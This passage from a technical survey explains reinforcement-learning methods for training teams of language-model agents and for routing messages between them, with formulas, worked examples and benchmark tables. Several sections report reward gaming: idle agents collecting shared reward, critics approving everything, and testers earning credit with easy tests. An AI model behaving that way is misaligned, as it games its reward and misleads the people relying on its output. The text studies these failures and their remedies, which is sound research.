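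Reinforcement learning uses failed runs more directly, by making the choices in them less likely. It still needs some difference in reward between runs, so it may also learn nothing from a task that the agents fail in eight out of eight runs.

Repeated imitation can increase the number of unsolved tasks. If most successful plans begin by sorting the list, each round makes sorting more common, until all eight attempts at a task begin that way. The team then fails every attempt at a task that requires the original order, and that task drops out of the training data. Counting the different plans among the eight runs after each round would reveal this narrowing early. Each round can also start from the original model when training on the new runs, as Chen and colleagues did on their debate tasks to avoid overfitting.

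## Training agents by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning draws on failed runs as well as successful ones. In its simplest use, it updates the agents' own weights. It can also train a controller that sets the links between agents, or a model that designs whole teams.

### The policy gradient and GRPO

Papers call the model in training a policy, because it determines how likely each output is for a given input. The policy gradient is the direction of change in its weights that raises the average reward fastest:

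gradient of average reward = average of [ r × gradient of log p( y | x ) ]

Here x is the input, y is an output the model wrote, p is the probability of that output, and r is its reward. The gradient of log p points towards weights that make y more likely, and training moves the weights in that direction in proportion to r. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, failures don't change the weights, and training amounts to imitating the successes. The usual remedy is to subtract the average reward from r. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average, and training now also moves the weights away from outputs that did worse than average.

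Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) estimates that average from a group of outputs for the same input. It replaces r with the advantage:

A = ( r − mean reward of the group ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four attempts at a task earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is +1.73 and each failure's is −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is 0. The 50 easy tasks that supplied most of the fine-tuning examples would therefore contribute nothing here, even without a cap.

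GRPO also limits how far the model can move before it collects new runs:

objective = average of min( ρ × A, clip( ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε ) × A )

ρ is the output's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it, and clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, training gains nothing by making a good output more than 1.2 times as likely, or by cutting a bad output's probability below 0.8 times its old value.

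### Why a team is harder to train

Now suppose the four attempts are runs of the planner, coder and tester on the second-largest value task, and every agent receives the advantage of its run. Comparing the four plans is fair because they answer the same prompt, but each program answers a different prompt because it follows a different plan. In the second run, the plan left out the word "distinct", and the coder gets −1 even though it implemented the plan faithfully.

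A shared reward can also credit poor work, as imitation does. A careless tester gets +1 whenever the program happens to be right. With enough runs, such mistakes partly cancel out, but runs use more resources than any other part of this kind of training.

Each agent's environment changes as the other agents learn. For example, a coding agent that has learned to satisfy a lenient testing agent may fail once training makes the tester stricter.

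### Comparing outputs that share a prompt

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, introduce AT-GRPO, which compares only outputs from the same agent at the same turn of the same run. Complete runs cannot supply such groups, because their histories differ after the first message. AT-GRPO therefore samples several outputs at every turn:

1. The software gives one agent its current prompt and samples four outputs.
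2. It scores each output and computes the advantages within this group of four.
3. It continues the run from the output with the highest score, and the next agent does the same.

In the example, the coder would write four programs from one plan, so a bad plan could no longer make one program look worse than another.

Each output's reward is the sum of a team score and an individual score. In a team of a coder and a tester, the team score is the share of hidden tests that the program passes. The coder's individual score is its own pass rate. The tester's individual score is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes. This penalizes incorrect tests but not easy ones. For a program meant to handle repeated values, the tester could get a full individual score by testing only a list without any.

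Continuing from the best output assumes that the output with the highest immediate score also has the best chance of leading to success at the end. It requires a score for every agent's output. For the example team, somebody would have to write a check for plans, such as one that tests whether a plan mentions every condition in the task.

These are the percentages of tasks solved with Qwen3 8B. Plan-Path involves finding a route across a grid, LiveCodeBench and CodeContests are sets of programming problems, and the other two are mathematics competitions. In the last row, each role has its own weights.

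| System | Plan-Path | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | AIME24 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 12.0 | 22.8 | 15.8 | 18.3 | 55.0 |
| Single agent, GRPO | 47.0 | 25.7 | 12.1 | 18.3 | 54.8 |
| Untrained team | 71.0 | 28.0 | 17.6 | 36.6 | 56.5 |
| Team, ordinary GRPO | 96.0 | 24.2 | 10.3 | 33.3 | 53.2 |
| Team, AT-GRPO | 96.0 | 33.1 | 18.1 | 57.0 | 56.6 |

The paper's headline result is that the team scored 96–99.5% on planning tasks, compared with 14–47% for a trained single agent. This overstates the benefit of training, because the team includes an agent that writes and runs code, and the single agent has no such tool. The untrained team is a better baseline. Compared with that baseline, AT-GRPO gained 25 points on Plan-Path and about six questions out of 30 on AIME24, but almost nothing on CodeContests and OlympiadBench. Ordinary GRPO made the team worse on all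 four programming and mathematics sets, which supports the case for fair groups. On Plan-Path, ordinary GRPO matched AT-GRPO with this model, but with the smaller Qwen3 1.7B it reached 82%, compared with 97% for AT-GRPO.

The agents also had to learn together. On Plan-Path with the 1.7B model, agents trained together solved 96% of tasks, compared with 16% for agents trained separately. Swapping the weights of the two jointly trained agents lowered their score to 6%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the tool agent computed a path for the box. Before training, the planning agent walked that path itself and hit a wall. After training, it first moved behind the box and then pushed it.

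### Separating a poor specialist from a poor choice of specialist

When a team of agents has to choose a specialist for each subtask, a failure can come from the specialist or from the choice. *MoRSE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains both. A planner splits a programming task into subtasks and records which depend on which. For each subtask, a merging agent combines the earlier results and an executing agent does the work. All the agents run on one frozen model and differ only in their adapters, small sets of extra weights that the software switches on for a particular call. Each role has its own adapter, and a router adds others from a shared pool by comparing the subtask's description with a learned profile of each adapter.

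During training, MoRSE tries several routes for each subtask, where a route is one combination of adapters. It samples several outputs per route, and a rule-based verifier scores each of them. With two routes and four outputs each, the credit might be:

| Route | Rewards | Mean | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Router's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +1 |
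| B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −1 |

The adapters learn from comparing outputs within a route, and the router learns from comparing the two routes' means. If all eight outputs formed one group, every success would get +1 and every failure −1, and route A's adapters would get credit for the router's good choice. Li and colleagues prove that splitting the credit makes the adapters' updates less noisy.

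With Qwen3 4B, the results on held-out tasks were:

| Version | Applications that run | Scientific programming steps solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained team | 72.5% | 20.4% |
| One fixed adapter, ordinary GRPO | 82.5% | 25.0% |
| Routed adapters, ordinary GRPO | 73.8% | 23.0% |
| Routed adapters, split credit | 86.3% | 29.0% |

Routing helped only when the credit was split. With ordinary GRPO, it did worse than a single fixed adapter. The full system beat the fixed adapter by only about three applications out of 80. Training added less on the larger Gemma 4 31B, where it raised the share of applications that run from 93.7% to 98.7%. With that model, the team solved 20% of whole scientific problems, the same as the single model. The rival teams in the main comparison were untrained, so it is not known whether MoRSE beats AT-GRPO.

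### Training agents to discuss

Training one agent at a time would keep its surroundings stable, but it can teach the agent not to cooperate. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, show this with a simple game. Sharing a partial idea earns less now than answering alone, but pays off later if the partner shares too. Sharing is the better choice when:

( R_syn − R_ind ) × π ≥ R_ind − R_col

Suppose the immediate reward for sharing (R_col) is 0.4, the reward for answering alone (R_ind) is 0.6, and the reward once cooperation has succeeded (R_syn) is 1. Sharing is then worthwhile only if the probability that the partner shares (π) is at least 0.5. An agent that trains with a fixed partner that shares 40% of the time will therefore learn to work alone. If both agents learn, each can respond as the other becomes more cooperative.

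MAPoRL applies this to debate. Each agent answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own over up to three turns. A scoring model, which the researchers trained on questions with known answers, estimates the probability V that each answer is correct. The reward for an answer in the first of three turns is:

reward = [ V(this answer) + γ × mean V(next turn) + γ² × mean V(last turn) ] / ( 1 + γ + γ² )

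The means are taken over all the agents, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later turns. An agent is therefore rewarded for a message that helps the others, even if its own answer was wrong. MAPoRL uses PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO in which a second network predicts the expected reward, so it doesn't need to compare a group of outputs.

Park and colleagues tested three-agent teams on a type of task the agents had not trained on. Agents trained on logical inference scored 67.7% on the school mathematics set GSM8K before discussion and 72.0% after it. Untrained agents started from the same score and fell to 64.0%. When agents trained on mathematics were tested on logical inference, their final score was 50.7%, compared with 46.8% for untrained agents. Models trained on either task did no better than the original model when they answered alone, so they had learned how to discuss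 rather than the subject matter.

Fine-tuning on good debates instead lowered accuracy by about 11 points in both later turns. The researchers had selected 1,280 of 12,800 debates for correct final answers and high scores. They ran only one round on few examples, so the result doesn't rule out fine-tuning in general. Extra rewards for useful behaviour made only a modest difference, and rewarding agents for persuading others of a correct answer did not help.

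A better team design can matter more than MAPoRL training. Zhao and colleagues paired the same small model, Phi-3-mini, with a partner that checks answers by running code. Without training, this team scored 84.4% on GSM8K, compared with 81.0% for MAPoRL. Training the team with AT-GRPO raised its score to 88.7%.

### Rewards that the agents generate themselves

For open-ended tasks there may be no known answers, even for training a scoring model. In CoMAS, the agents' own discussion supplies the reward. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, choose an agent at random for each step of a round:

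1. An agent writes a solution.
2. An agent lists the errors in it.
3. An agent reads both and gives a score of 3 if the solution is correct, 2 if it has minor flaws, or 1 if the criticism identifies a fatal error.
4. The solver receives (score − 1) / 2 and the critic receives (3 − score) / 2.

If the critic points out that the program fails on the list 5, 5, 3 and the scorer agrees, the score is 1, so the critic earns 1 and the solver earns 0. Their rewards always add up to 1, so they cannot both increase their rewards by agreeing. The scorer receives 0 for a readable score and −1 otherwise, so its reward does not depend on which side it favours.

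The scorer can give the right score for the wrong reason. In one task, the solver had to find the length of a copper wire but used a radius ten times too large. The critic noticed this error but also listed others that did not exist. The scorer correctly gave the solution a 1, but attributed the mistake to the value of π instead of the radius.

CoMAS trained four copies of Qwen2.5 3B on 2,000 tasks in mathematics, programming and science. Single answers improved by an average of 1.5 points over seven benchmarks, majority votes by 2.0 and debates by 1.8. The headline gain of 19.8 points is for GSM8K in AutoGen, where training raised the score from 52.6% to 72.4%, still below the 84.0% that the untrained model reached with a single answer. A version of CoMAS with only one agent gained 20.8 points in the same test, and four agents based on a 7B model gained 2.6. The 19.8-point gain is therefore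 weak evidence that learning from other agents helps. The averages are better evidence, because majority votes and debates became slightly worse in the one-agent version.

Multi-Agent Evolve also generates the questions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, use one model in three roles:

1. The proposer writes a question, sometimes after seeing an example.
2. The judge rates the question's quality, and questions rated at least 0.7 out of 1 enter a pool.
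3. The solver answers the new question several times and the judge scores the answers. The question's difficulty is 1 minus their average score.
4. The proposer's reward is the average of quality, difficulty and correct formatting.
5. The solver answers a question from the pool. Half of its reward is the judge's score and half is for formatting.
6. The judge rates an answer and receives a reward for formatting alone. One update then changes the shared weights for all three roles.

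If the format is right, the proposer earns 0.8 for a clear question of quality 0.9 and difficulty 0.5. It earns 0.63 for an easy question of quality 0.9 and difficulty 0, but 0.7 for an unsolvable question of quality 0.2 and difficulty 0.9. The pool therefore needs its quality threshold, because the reward alone would favour the unsolvable question over the easy one.

The results, averaged over 22 benchmarks with Qwen2.5 3B, were:

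| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 55.3 |
| Fine-tuned on 967 questions with answers | 53.9 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, starting from 16 questions by the model | 58.5 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, with the 967 questions but no answers | 59.9 |
| The same, without training the solver | 57.8 |
| The same, without training the proposer | 57.9 |
| The same, without training the judge | 57.2 |
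| The same, without the quality threshold | 56.2 |
| The same, without formatting rewards | 59.4 |

Removing the quality threshold reduced performance the most. The version without solver training still beat the original model by 2.5 points, which is possible because the roles share weights, so training the proposer and judge also changes the solver.

### Agents that stop contributing

When agents share a reward, one of them can do nothing and still collect it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found this in ReMA, where one agent plans and another calculates. As training went on, the calculating agent increasingly left its messages blank or copied the planner. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's access to one message and recorded how much the probabilities for the next message changed. The calculating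 agent's influence fell almost to zero, and accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. An instruction to avoid trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6% but did not restore the balance of influence between the agents.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a formula that divides each run's contribution by its number of turns. Each message has a weight of 1/2 in a successful two-turn run, but only 1/6 in an equally successful six-turn run. Training therefore favours short runs, and blank replies tend to shorten a run. They argue that the bias also protects short runs that fail, but under their formula each message in a short failure receives a larger penalty. The explanation is therefore most convincing for tasks that the agents usually solve.

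Dr. MAMR combines three remedies. It drops the division by the number of turns. It adds a measure of each message's influence to the advantage, averaged over similar messages in other runs so that one unusual wording matters less. It lets the calculating agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards the agent if hiding that work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

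| System, based on Qwen2.5 7B | Average of seven mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Single agent, GRPO | 55.1 |
| Untrained team | 50.2 |
| ReMA | 52.0 |
| Dr. MAMR | 58.4 |

Dr. MAMR scored 52.3% on OlympiadBench. Its score fell to 47.9% with the division by turns restored, to 45.3% without the influence measure, and to 50.6% without restarts, so all three remedies helped. Unlike ReMA, the trained team also beat a trained single agent.

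However, an agent can influence its teammates without being useful, as when a tester rejects every program the coder writes. COPPER avoids this problem by removing one agent's reflection and measuring the change in the team's result, but this requires extra runs. Where a check exists for each role, the individual scores in AT-GRPO take less computation, and an idle tester would earn no credit for valid tests.

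### Judges that change along with the solver

A judge trained alongside the solver may become more lenient or stricter without becoming more accurate. Xue and colleagues produced both failures by removing parts of CoMAS. In one version, critics voted directly on solutions and were rewarded for agreeing with each other. They soon approved everything, and the average reward rose towards its maximum. In another version, agents scored solutions without reading any criticism and became steadily stricter. Both versions performed worse on average than the untrained model. The full system kept the average reward near 0.5 because the critic gained whatever the solver lost.

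A stable reward doesn't guarantee a stable judge. Xue and colleagues compared the full system's rewards with known answers during training:

| Training step | Solver's accuracy | Approved solutions that were correct | Correct solutions that were approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.4% | 39.5% | 20.3% |
| 10 | 42.1% | 46.3% | 38.1% |
| 20 | 43.3% | 46.7% | 35.0% |
| 30 | 45.8% | 50.1% | 29.0% |

The researchers interpret these figures as evidence that the rewards grew more accurate. The system's approvals did become more reliable, but after step 10 it rejected a growing share of correct solutions. Its solver was still improving when training ended, so the effect of training longer is unknown.

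Multi-Agent Evolve has a related weakness. Its judge's reward doesn't depend on whether the scores are right. The judge also shares weights with the solver and changes whenever the solver learns, so even the version without judge training doesn't test a fixed judge. Chen and colleagues report improvement over more than 250 steps, and the quality threshold protects the pool of questions, but the judge applies that threshold. A builder can detect drift by regularly checking the judge against a small set of questions with known answers, as Xue and colleagues did.

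### Weights, rewards and compute

| System | Weights | Source of the reward | Scale of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-GRPO | Shared or separate | Verifier | 1.7B and 8B models, 150 steps on eight H100 processors |
| MoRSE | Shared, with adapters | Verifier | 4B to 31B models, training 0.05% to 0.17% of the weights |
| MAPoRL | Separate | Scoring model trained on known answers | 3B to 8B models, 12,800 problems per task |
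| Dr. MAMR | Shared | Known answers, influence and restarts | 3B to 14B models |
| CoMAS | Separate | Judge | Four 3B models, 12.5 hours, 480 GB of memory |
| Multi-Agent Evolve | Shared | Judge | One 3B model, over 250 steps with batches of 128 |

As in fine-tuning, separate weights suit roles that need different skills. In AT-GRPO with the 1.7B model, separate weights raised the coder and tester's score on LiveCodeBench from 20.9% to 24.0%. On OlympiadBench, where both agents do mathematics, shared weights did better than separate ones (39.6% against 35.2%), probably because each agent could learn from the other's examples. Adapters are a compromise that needs little extra memory.

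An individual reward gives each agent a clearer signal, but somebody has to design it, and an agent may earn it without helping the team. AT-GRPO did nearly as well when it rewarded only the team's final success and passing a format check. Its score on Plan-Path fell from 93% to 89% with the shared-weight 8B model, and its score on Sudoku stayed at 99.5%. This simpler reward is a sensible starting point for tasks with a reliable final check.

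The evidence on judges is encouraging but limited to small models. Xue and colleagues also trained a version of MAPoRL with a verifier on the same 2,000 tasks. It improved single answers by an average of 1.1 points, while CoMAS, which uses a judge, improved them by 1.5. This shows that a team can learn something without a verifier, but not that a judge is better, because the two systems differ in more than the source of the reward.

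Teams need more computing resources to train than single agents, but the extra time depends on how much work can run in parallel. In CoMAS, going from one agent to four multiplied the text generated by about 16 and the memory by four, but training time rose only from 11.7 to 12.5 hours. In AT-GRPO, a training step on programming tasks using four H100 processors took about ten minutes for the team and five for a single agent, so 150 steps would take the team about 25 hours. On games, the team generated its runs in 1.5 minutes, compared with 2.8 for the single agent, because it solved the puzzles in fewer turns.

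## Changing who works with whom by fixed rules and learned routing

Some systems use a fixed formula to change which agents take part and which agents receive each other's messages. Others train a program to choose the links between agents or the next agent.

### AgentNet: forward, split or execute

Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentNet*, describe a team with no central coordinator. Each agent has a skill profile, a list of numbers that rates its abilities. When a task arrives, the software gives it to the agent whose profile fits best, and that agent does one of three things:

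- Forward: it passes the whole task to a better-matched agent.
- Split: it does the parts that suit it and passes on the rest.
- Execute: it completes the task itself.

Each agent's language model makes this choice after reading similar cases from the agent's memory. In one example, the team had to identify the correct order of English adjectives. The first three agents each used a model call only to forward the question. The fourth worked out the rule, and the fifth confirmed the answer, which was correct.

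After each task, AgentNet updates the weight of every link between agents that worked together:

new weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × success

This is a running average in which α sets how much the past counts. AgentNet removes links whose weight does not exceed a cut-off. It updates the skill profiles with a similar average.

Yang and colleagues let teams of three agents practise, then tested them on 140 mathematics problems, 100 logic questions and 100 tasks that require calling software tools. The table shows the percentage solved. GPTSwarm learns its links by training. "Best single agent" is the highest score among five single-agent methods on each set.

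| Model | System | Mathematics | Logic | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Best single agent | 89.3 | 92 | 29 |
| | GPTSwarm | 72.1 | 90 | 21 |
| | AgentNet | 92.9 | 94 | 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Best single agent | 77.1 | 85 | 24 |
| | GPTSwarm | 85.0 | 86 | 13 |
| | AgentNet | 85.0 | 86 | 29 |
| Qwen-turbo | Best single agent | 76.4 | 74 | 28 |
| | GPTSwarm | 79.3 | 75 | 30 |
| | AgentNet | 81.4 | 92 | 32 |

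AgentNet's lead over the best single agent is large in two of the nine comparisons. In the other seven, the lead is one to seven questions.

Practice raised AgentNet's scores with GPT-4o-mini from 77.9% to 85% on the mathematics problems and from 76% to 86% on the logic questions. But practice also fills the memories and updates the skill profiles, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the link weights. In the paper's pseudocode, a forwarding agent chooses among all the others by skill, without using the weights, so they may account for little of the gain. In another test, choosing at random between forwarding, splitting and executing lowered performance more than choosing the next agent at random.

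### How a running average can remove a good link

Suppose the example team uses this rule with α at 0.8, so new weight = 0.8 × old weight + 0.2 × success, where success is 1 or 0. A new link from the tester to the planner starts at 0.5. If the first three runs that use it fail, its weight falls to 0.40, then 0.32, then 0.256. If the cut-off is 0.3, the loop removes the link after the third failure.

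The rule may remove a good link. If runs that use a link succeed 70% of the time, the chance that its first three uses all fail is 0.3³, or 2.7%. A team of ten agents has 90 possible one-way links, so even if all of them were this good, the rule would remove two or three on average within their first three uses. It can also remove an established link, because four failures in a row lower a weight of 0.7 to 0.287. These failures may have nothing to do with the link, as when several hard tasks arrive together. Removal is permanent because no later success can raise the link's weight.

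Several changes to the rule reduce this risk:

- A higher starting weight gives a link more time. AgentNet's links start at 1, from which six straight failures, not three, would take the weight below 0.3.
- A slower average has a similar effect. With α at 0.95, a link that starts at 0.5 survives nine failures in a row, but a useless link also lasts longer.
- Occasional retesting, such as sending one task in 20 over a removed link, lets the loop correct a wrong removal.
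- A comparison with the team's usual result on similar tasks prevents a link from losing weight just because its tasks were hard.

Yang and colleagues list exploration as an open problem for AgentNet, whose routers choose from a small, fixed set of candidates.

### DyLAN: ranking agents and dropping the weakest

DyLAN uses the agents' opinions of each other to decide who belongs on the team. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*, start with a trial in which a large group of candidates answers in rounds. In each round, every agent reads and rates the answers from the round before. DyLAN then works backwards from the last round:

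contribution of agent i = sum over agents j in the next round of ( contribution of j × j's rating of i )

Suppose agents A and B have contributions of 0.6 and 0.4 in the last round. A rates the earlier answers of A, B and C at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and B rates them at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. C's contribution to the earlier round is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10, compared with 0.42 for A and 0.48 for B. DyLAN adds up each agent's contributions over all rounds and keeps the agents with the highest totals, so it would drop C first.

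The selected team then works on the real tasks. Partway through, a separate model ranks the current answers, and only the top-ranked agents continue. The team stops as soon as more than two-thirds of its agents agree.

These results are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that is now several years old. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

| Team | HumanEval | Model calls per task | MMLU | Model calls per task |
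|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 73.2% | 1 | 66.4% | 1 |
| All candidates (12 and 7 agents) | 76.2% | 23.0 | 69.5% | 8.3 |
| Selected team (8 and 4 agents) | 82.9% | 16.9 | 70.5% | 4.4 |

The call counts mostly exclude the trial that selects the team. Most of the reduction in calls on MMLU came from stopping early. Without early stopping, the selected team needed 13 calls per question and scored 70.1%. Dropping agents partway through raised accuracy by 0.6 points on MMLU and 1.9 points on MATH.

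The paper's headline gain of 25 points is for college mathematics, where accuracy rose from 40% to 65%. Liu and colleagues used a fifth of the MMLU questions, about 20 of them in that subject, so the gain is about five questions. The selected team was a mathematician, a programmer, an economist and a lawyer. Smaller teams were not always better. On HumanEval, a team of three programmers and two reviewers scored 75.6%, slightly below the full group of 12.

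### SelfOrg: rebuilding the graph in every round

Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025), in *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that the best links depend on what the agents have just written, since the same agent may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Their system, SelfOrg, needs no training and no judge:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
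2. A small model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. SelfOrg estimates each agent's contribution as the cosine similarity between its answer and the average answer. This is a cheap substitute for the Shapley value.
4. Each agent receives messages from up to two others whose answers resemble its own. SelfOrg breaks any loop by deleting a link from a lower-scoring agent to a higher-scoring one.
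5. The agents answer again in order, starting with the strongest contributor, and SelfOrg rebuilds the graph from the new answers.

After at most three rounds, the team returns the answer closest to a weighted average of them all.

The contribution score measures agreement rather than correctness, so it works if correct answers resemble each other while wrong ones differ. Tastan and colleagues checked this by asking a small model each of 21 questions 100 times. For every question, the correct answer was more common than any single wrong answer, though for one the margin was only 23 to 21. As with majority voting, the assumption fails when most agents share a misreading, and SelfOrg then sends the mistake to the others.

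With Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, the averages over seven benchmarks and the total tokens were:

| System | Accuracy | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 41.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| SelfOrg | 45.1% | 25.4 million | 11.2 million |
| DyLAN | 37.8% | 42.0 million | 13.1 million |
| MacNet | 36.6% | 7.2 million | 11.9 million |
| G-Designer | 33.5% | Not reported | Not reported |

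SelfOrg was the only team in this table to beat the single model, and its advantage shrank to 1.1 points with the 72B version of Qwen2.5. Self-consistency is a fairer baseline than a single answer, and SelfOrg beat it by 0.8 points on a set of arithmetic problems and 2.2 on MATH with the small model. Rebuilding the graph, SelfOrg's distinguishing feature, added only 0.6 points on one benchmark and 1.4 on another compared with keeping the first graph.

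Tastan and colleagues also built a team from four different models. It solved 66.1% of a set of algebra questions, compared with 53.9% from picking one of the four at random for each question. But the best of the four solved 76.4% alone, so testing each model and using the best one would have worked better than the team.

### GPTSwarm: learning the probability of each link

Three agents have six possible one-way links, each present or absent, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible graphs. Ten agents have 90 possible links and about 10²⁷ graphs, far too many to test. GPTSwarm, the system described in *Language Agents as Optimizable Graphs* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024), therefore assigns each link a probability and trains the probabilities. It samples several graphs, runs the team with each one, and makes the links in high-scoring graphs more likely.

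The training method is REINFORCE, a simple form of policy gradient, used here to reward the choice of a graph instead of a text. *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) describes a version in which the sampler adds links one at a time and avoids loops, so the example team could not have links from coder to tester and from tester to coder in the same graph.

For a single link, suppose the software stores a number θ and computes the link's probability as p = σ(θ), using the same σ as in preference training. At θ = 0, the probability is 0.5. If a sampled graph contains the link, the gradient of log p is 1 − p, or 0.5. Suppose that graph scores 0.5 above the baseline, which is the average reward, and the step size is 1:

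new θ = 0 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so new p = σ(0.25) ≈ 0.56

If the graph had scored just as well without the link, the probability would have fallen to 0.44. Runs without the link therefore also change the probability, whereas they don't affect AgentNet's running average. *The Society of HiveMind* (2025) reports that subtracting a baseline made training reach good graphs faster.

A few unlucky scores do less lasting damage here. If three graphs in a row contain the link and each scores 0.5 below the baseline, the link's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.44, then 0.37, then 0.30. The sampler still includes the link in about three of the next ten graphs, so later successes can raise its probability again. The link can recover this way only until developers stop training and freeze the graph.

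Learning links this way takes many runs. When *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) used GPTSwarm for comparison, each update required 20 sampled graphs, and training used 40 to 80 questions. Links started at a probability of 0.1 and the step size was 0.4, so one graph that scored 0.5 above the baseline would have raised the probability of a link it contained only to about 0.12.

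Training the links between agents can protect a team from malicious members. In *The Society of HiveMind*, when some agents gave malicious answers, performance fell by 10–15% in most teams with untrained links but remained stable in teams with trained links. There is weaker evidence that training the links makes a team without malicious agents more accurate. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) found that GPTSwarm was better at removing links from a fully connected team, which reduces the number of messages, than at improving the team's results, and that better prompts improved results more.

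### Puppeteer and G-Designer: routing that depends on the task

GPTSwarm learns one set of probabilities for a whole range of tasks. Puppeteer, a system from 2025, instead trains a central controller that reads the work so far and picks the next agent. After a failed test it can return to the coder, and on a simple task it can skip the planner. The controller also learns by REINFORCE, and its reward falls as the team uses more computation:

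reward = quality of the result − λ × computation used

Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and each model call subtracts 0.05. A run that succeeds in four calls earns 0.8, one that succeeds in ten earns 0.5, and one that fails in four earns −0.2. Training then favours short sequences that still solve the task. If the penalty weight λ is too high, the controller learns to stop before the tester checks the program, because the extra calls would lower the average reward more than the occasional failure does.

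*G-Designer* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trains a graph neural network, which processes points and the links between them, to generate a communication graph from the task and the agents' roles before work begins. The aim is to leave out unnecessary links. In the example team, a hard programming task might get all three links and an easy one only the link from coder to tester.

G-Designer's generator fixes the graph before it receives any answers. Tastan and colleagues attribute its low score with the 1.5B model to this, since that model's answers are often wrong in ways that can't be predicted from the task and the roles. They did not test G-Designer with larger models because it needs its own training, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform with stronger agents.

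Later generators take more into account. *CARD* adds information about changes to the models and tools, which could otherwise make a learned graph out of date. *Assemble Your Crew* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ARG-Designer, which also chooses the number of agents and their roles before linking them.

### Topological coherence: keeping links, jobs and memories consistent

Changing one link can break something else. If a loop gives the job of writing tests to the coder, the tester needs a new message containing those tests, and the coder needs the tester's lesson about repeated values. *Topological Coherence for Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that jobs, messages and memories should all follow from the structure of the task. Its system, ToCoMAS, receives a graph of which subtasks depend on which. It groups subtasks that use similar tools,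 gives each group to one agent, and links two agents wherever a subtask of one depends on the other's work. Each group has a private memory, which moves with the work if another agent takes over.

After a task, ToCoMAS proposes one change to its structure. It checks that every subtask still has a capable agent and every dependency still has a link, then reruns the task with the new structure. If the reward, which includes a penalty for cost, is higher, ToCoMAS keeps the change for later tasks. The task's score comes from the first attempt, so the second cannot inflate it.

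| System, with Qwen3.8 27B | Office tasks (WorkBench) | Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|
| Single model call | 19.3% | 9.8% |
| Best rival | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| ToCoMAS, fixed structure | 71.2% | Not reported |
| ToCoMAS | 77.7% | 48.0% |

On the office tasks, ToCoMAS beat the best rival by 15.5 points. Self-improvement accounts for 6.5 of those points, and the other 9 were there before the structure began to change. On a third benchmark, built to test cooperation, ToCoMAS completed 14.3% of workflows, while no rival completed more than 4%. When the researchers replaced its links with fixed ones that didn't follow the dependencies, ToCoMAS completed none.

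At the same level of progress on the office tasks, ToCoMAS used fewer tokens than two teams with fixed structures, but more than a single call and more than ADAS, which designs systems automatically. It also needs someone to supply a correct task graph. If the graph for the second-largest value task left out the step that removes duplicates, the program would be wrong even if every link were coherent.

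### What rules and training can each find

| System | What determines the links | What it needs beforehand | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNet | Skill matching and a running average | Practice tasks | Weights, skill profiles and memories |
| DyLAN | Ratings by other agents | A trial for each type of task | The selected team |
| SelfOrg | Similarity between answers | Nothing | Nothing |
| GPTSwarm | Trained probabilities | Many scored runs | The trained graph |
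| Puppeteer | A trained controller | Many scored runs | The controller |
| G-Designer | A trained generator | Many scored runs | The generator |
| ToCoMAS | Dependencies between subtasks | A task graph and a way to score runs | Accepted changes |

A fixed rule needs almost no computation beyond the runs themselves, and a person can check it. If the link from tester to planner disappears, they can find the three failures that removed it in the log. But the rule can only reweight or select what already exists. It cannot write a better prompt for the tester, and if no candidate can parse dates, ranking the candidates doesn't help. EvoMAC goes further by creating new coding agents after a diagnosis.

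A trained router has the same limit, but it can learn when a link is useful. If the planner helps on long tasks but hinders the other agents on short ones, a running average over all tasks would give the planner's link to the coder a middling weight. Puppeteer or G-Designer could learn to include the planner only on long tasks. GPTSwarm could not, because its link probabilities do not depend on the task. A trained router's choices depend on many parameters, so a developer has to test it on different tasks to find out what it has learned.

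The results do not show that training the links between agents generally works better than setting them by a rule. AgentNet matched or beat GPTSwarm in all nine comparisons, but AgentNet also had memories of past tasks. A fair test would compare a fixed graph, a running average and a trained router with the same agents, memories and total number of runs, including training runs.

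## Searching over whole system designs

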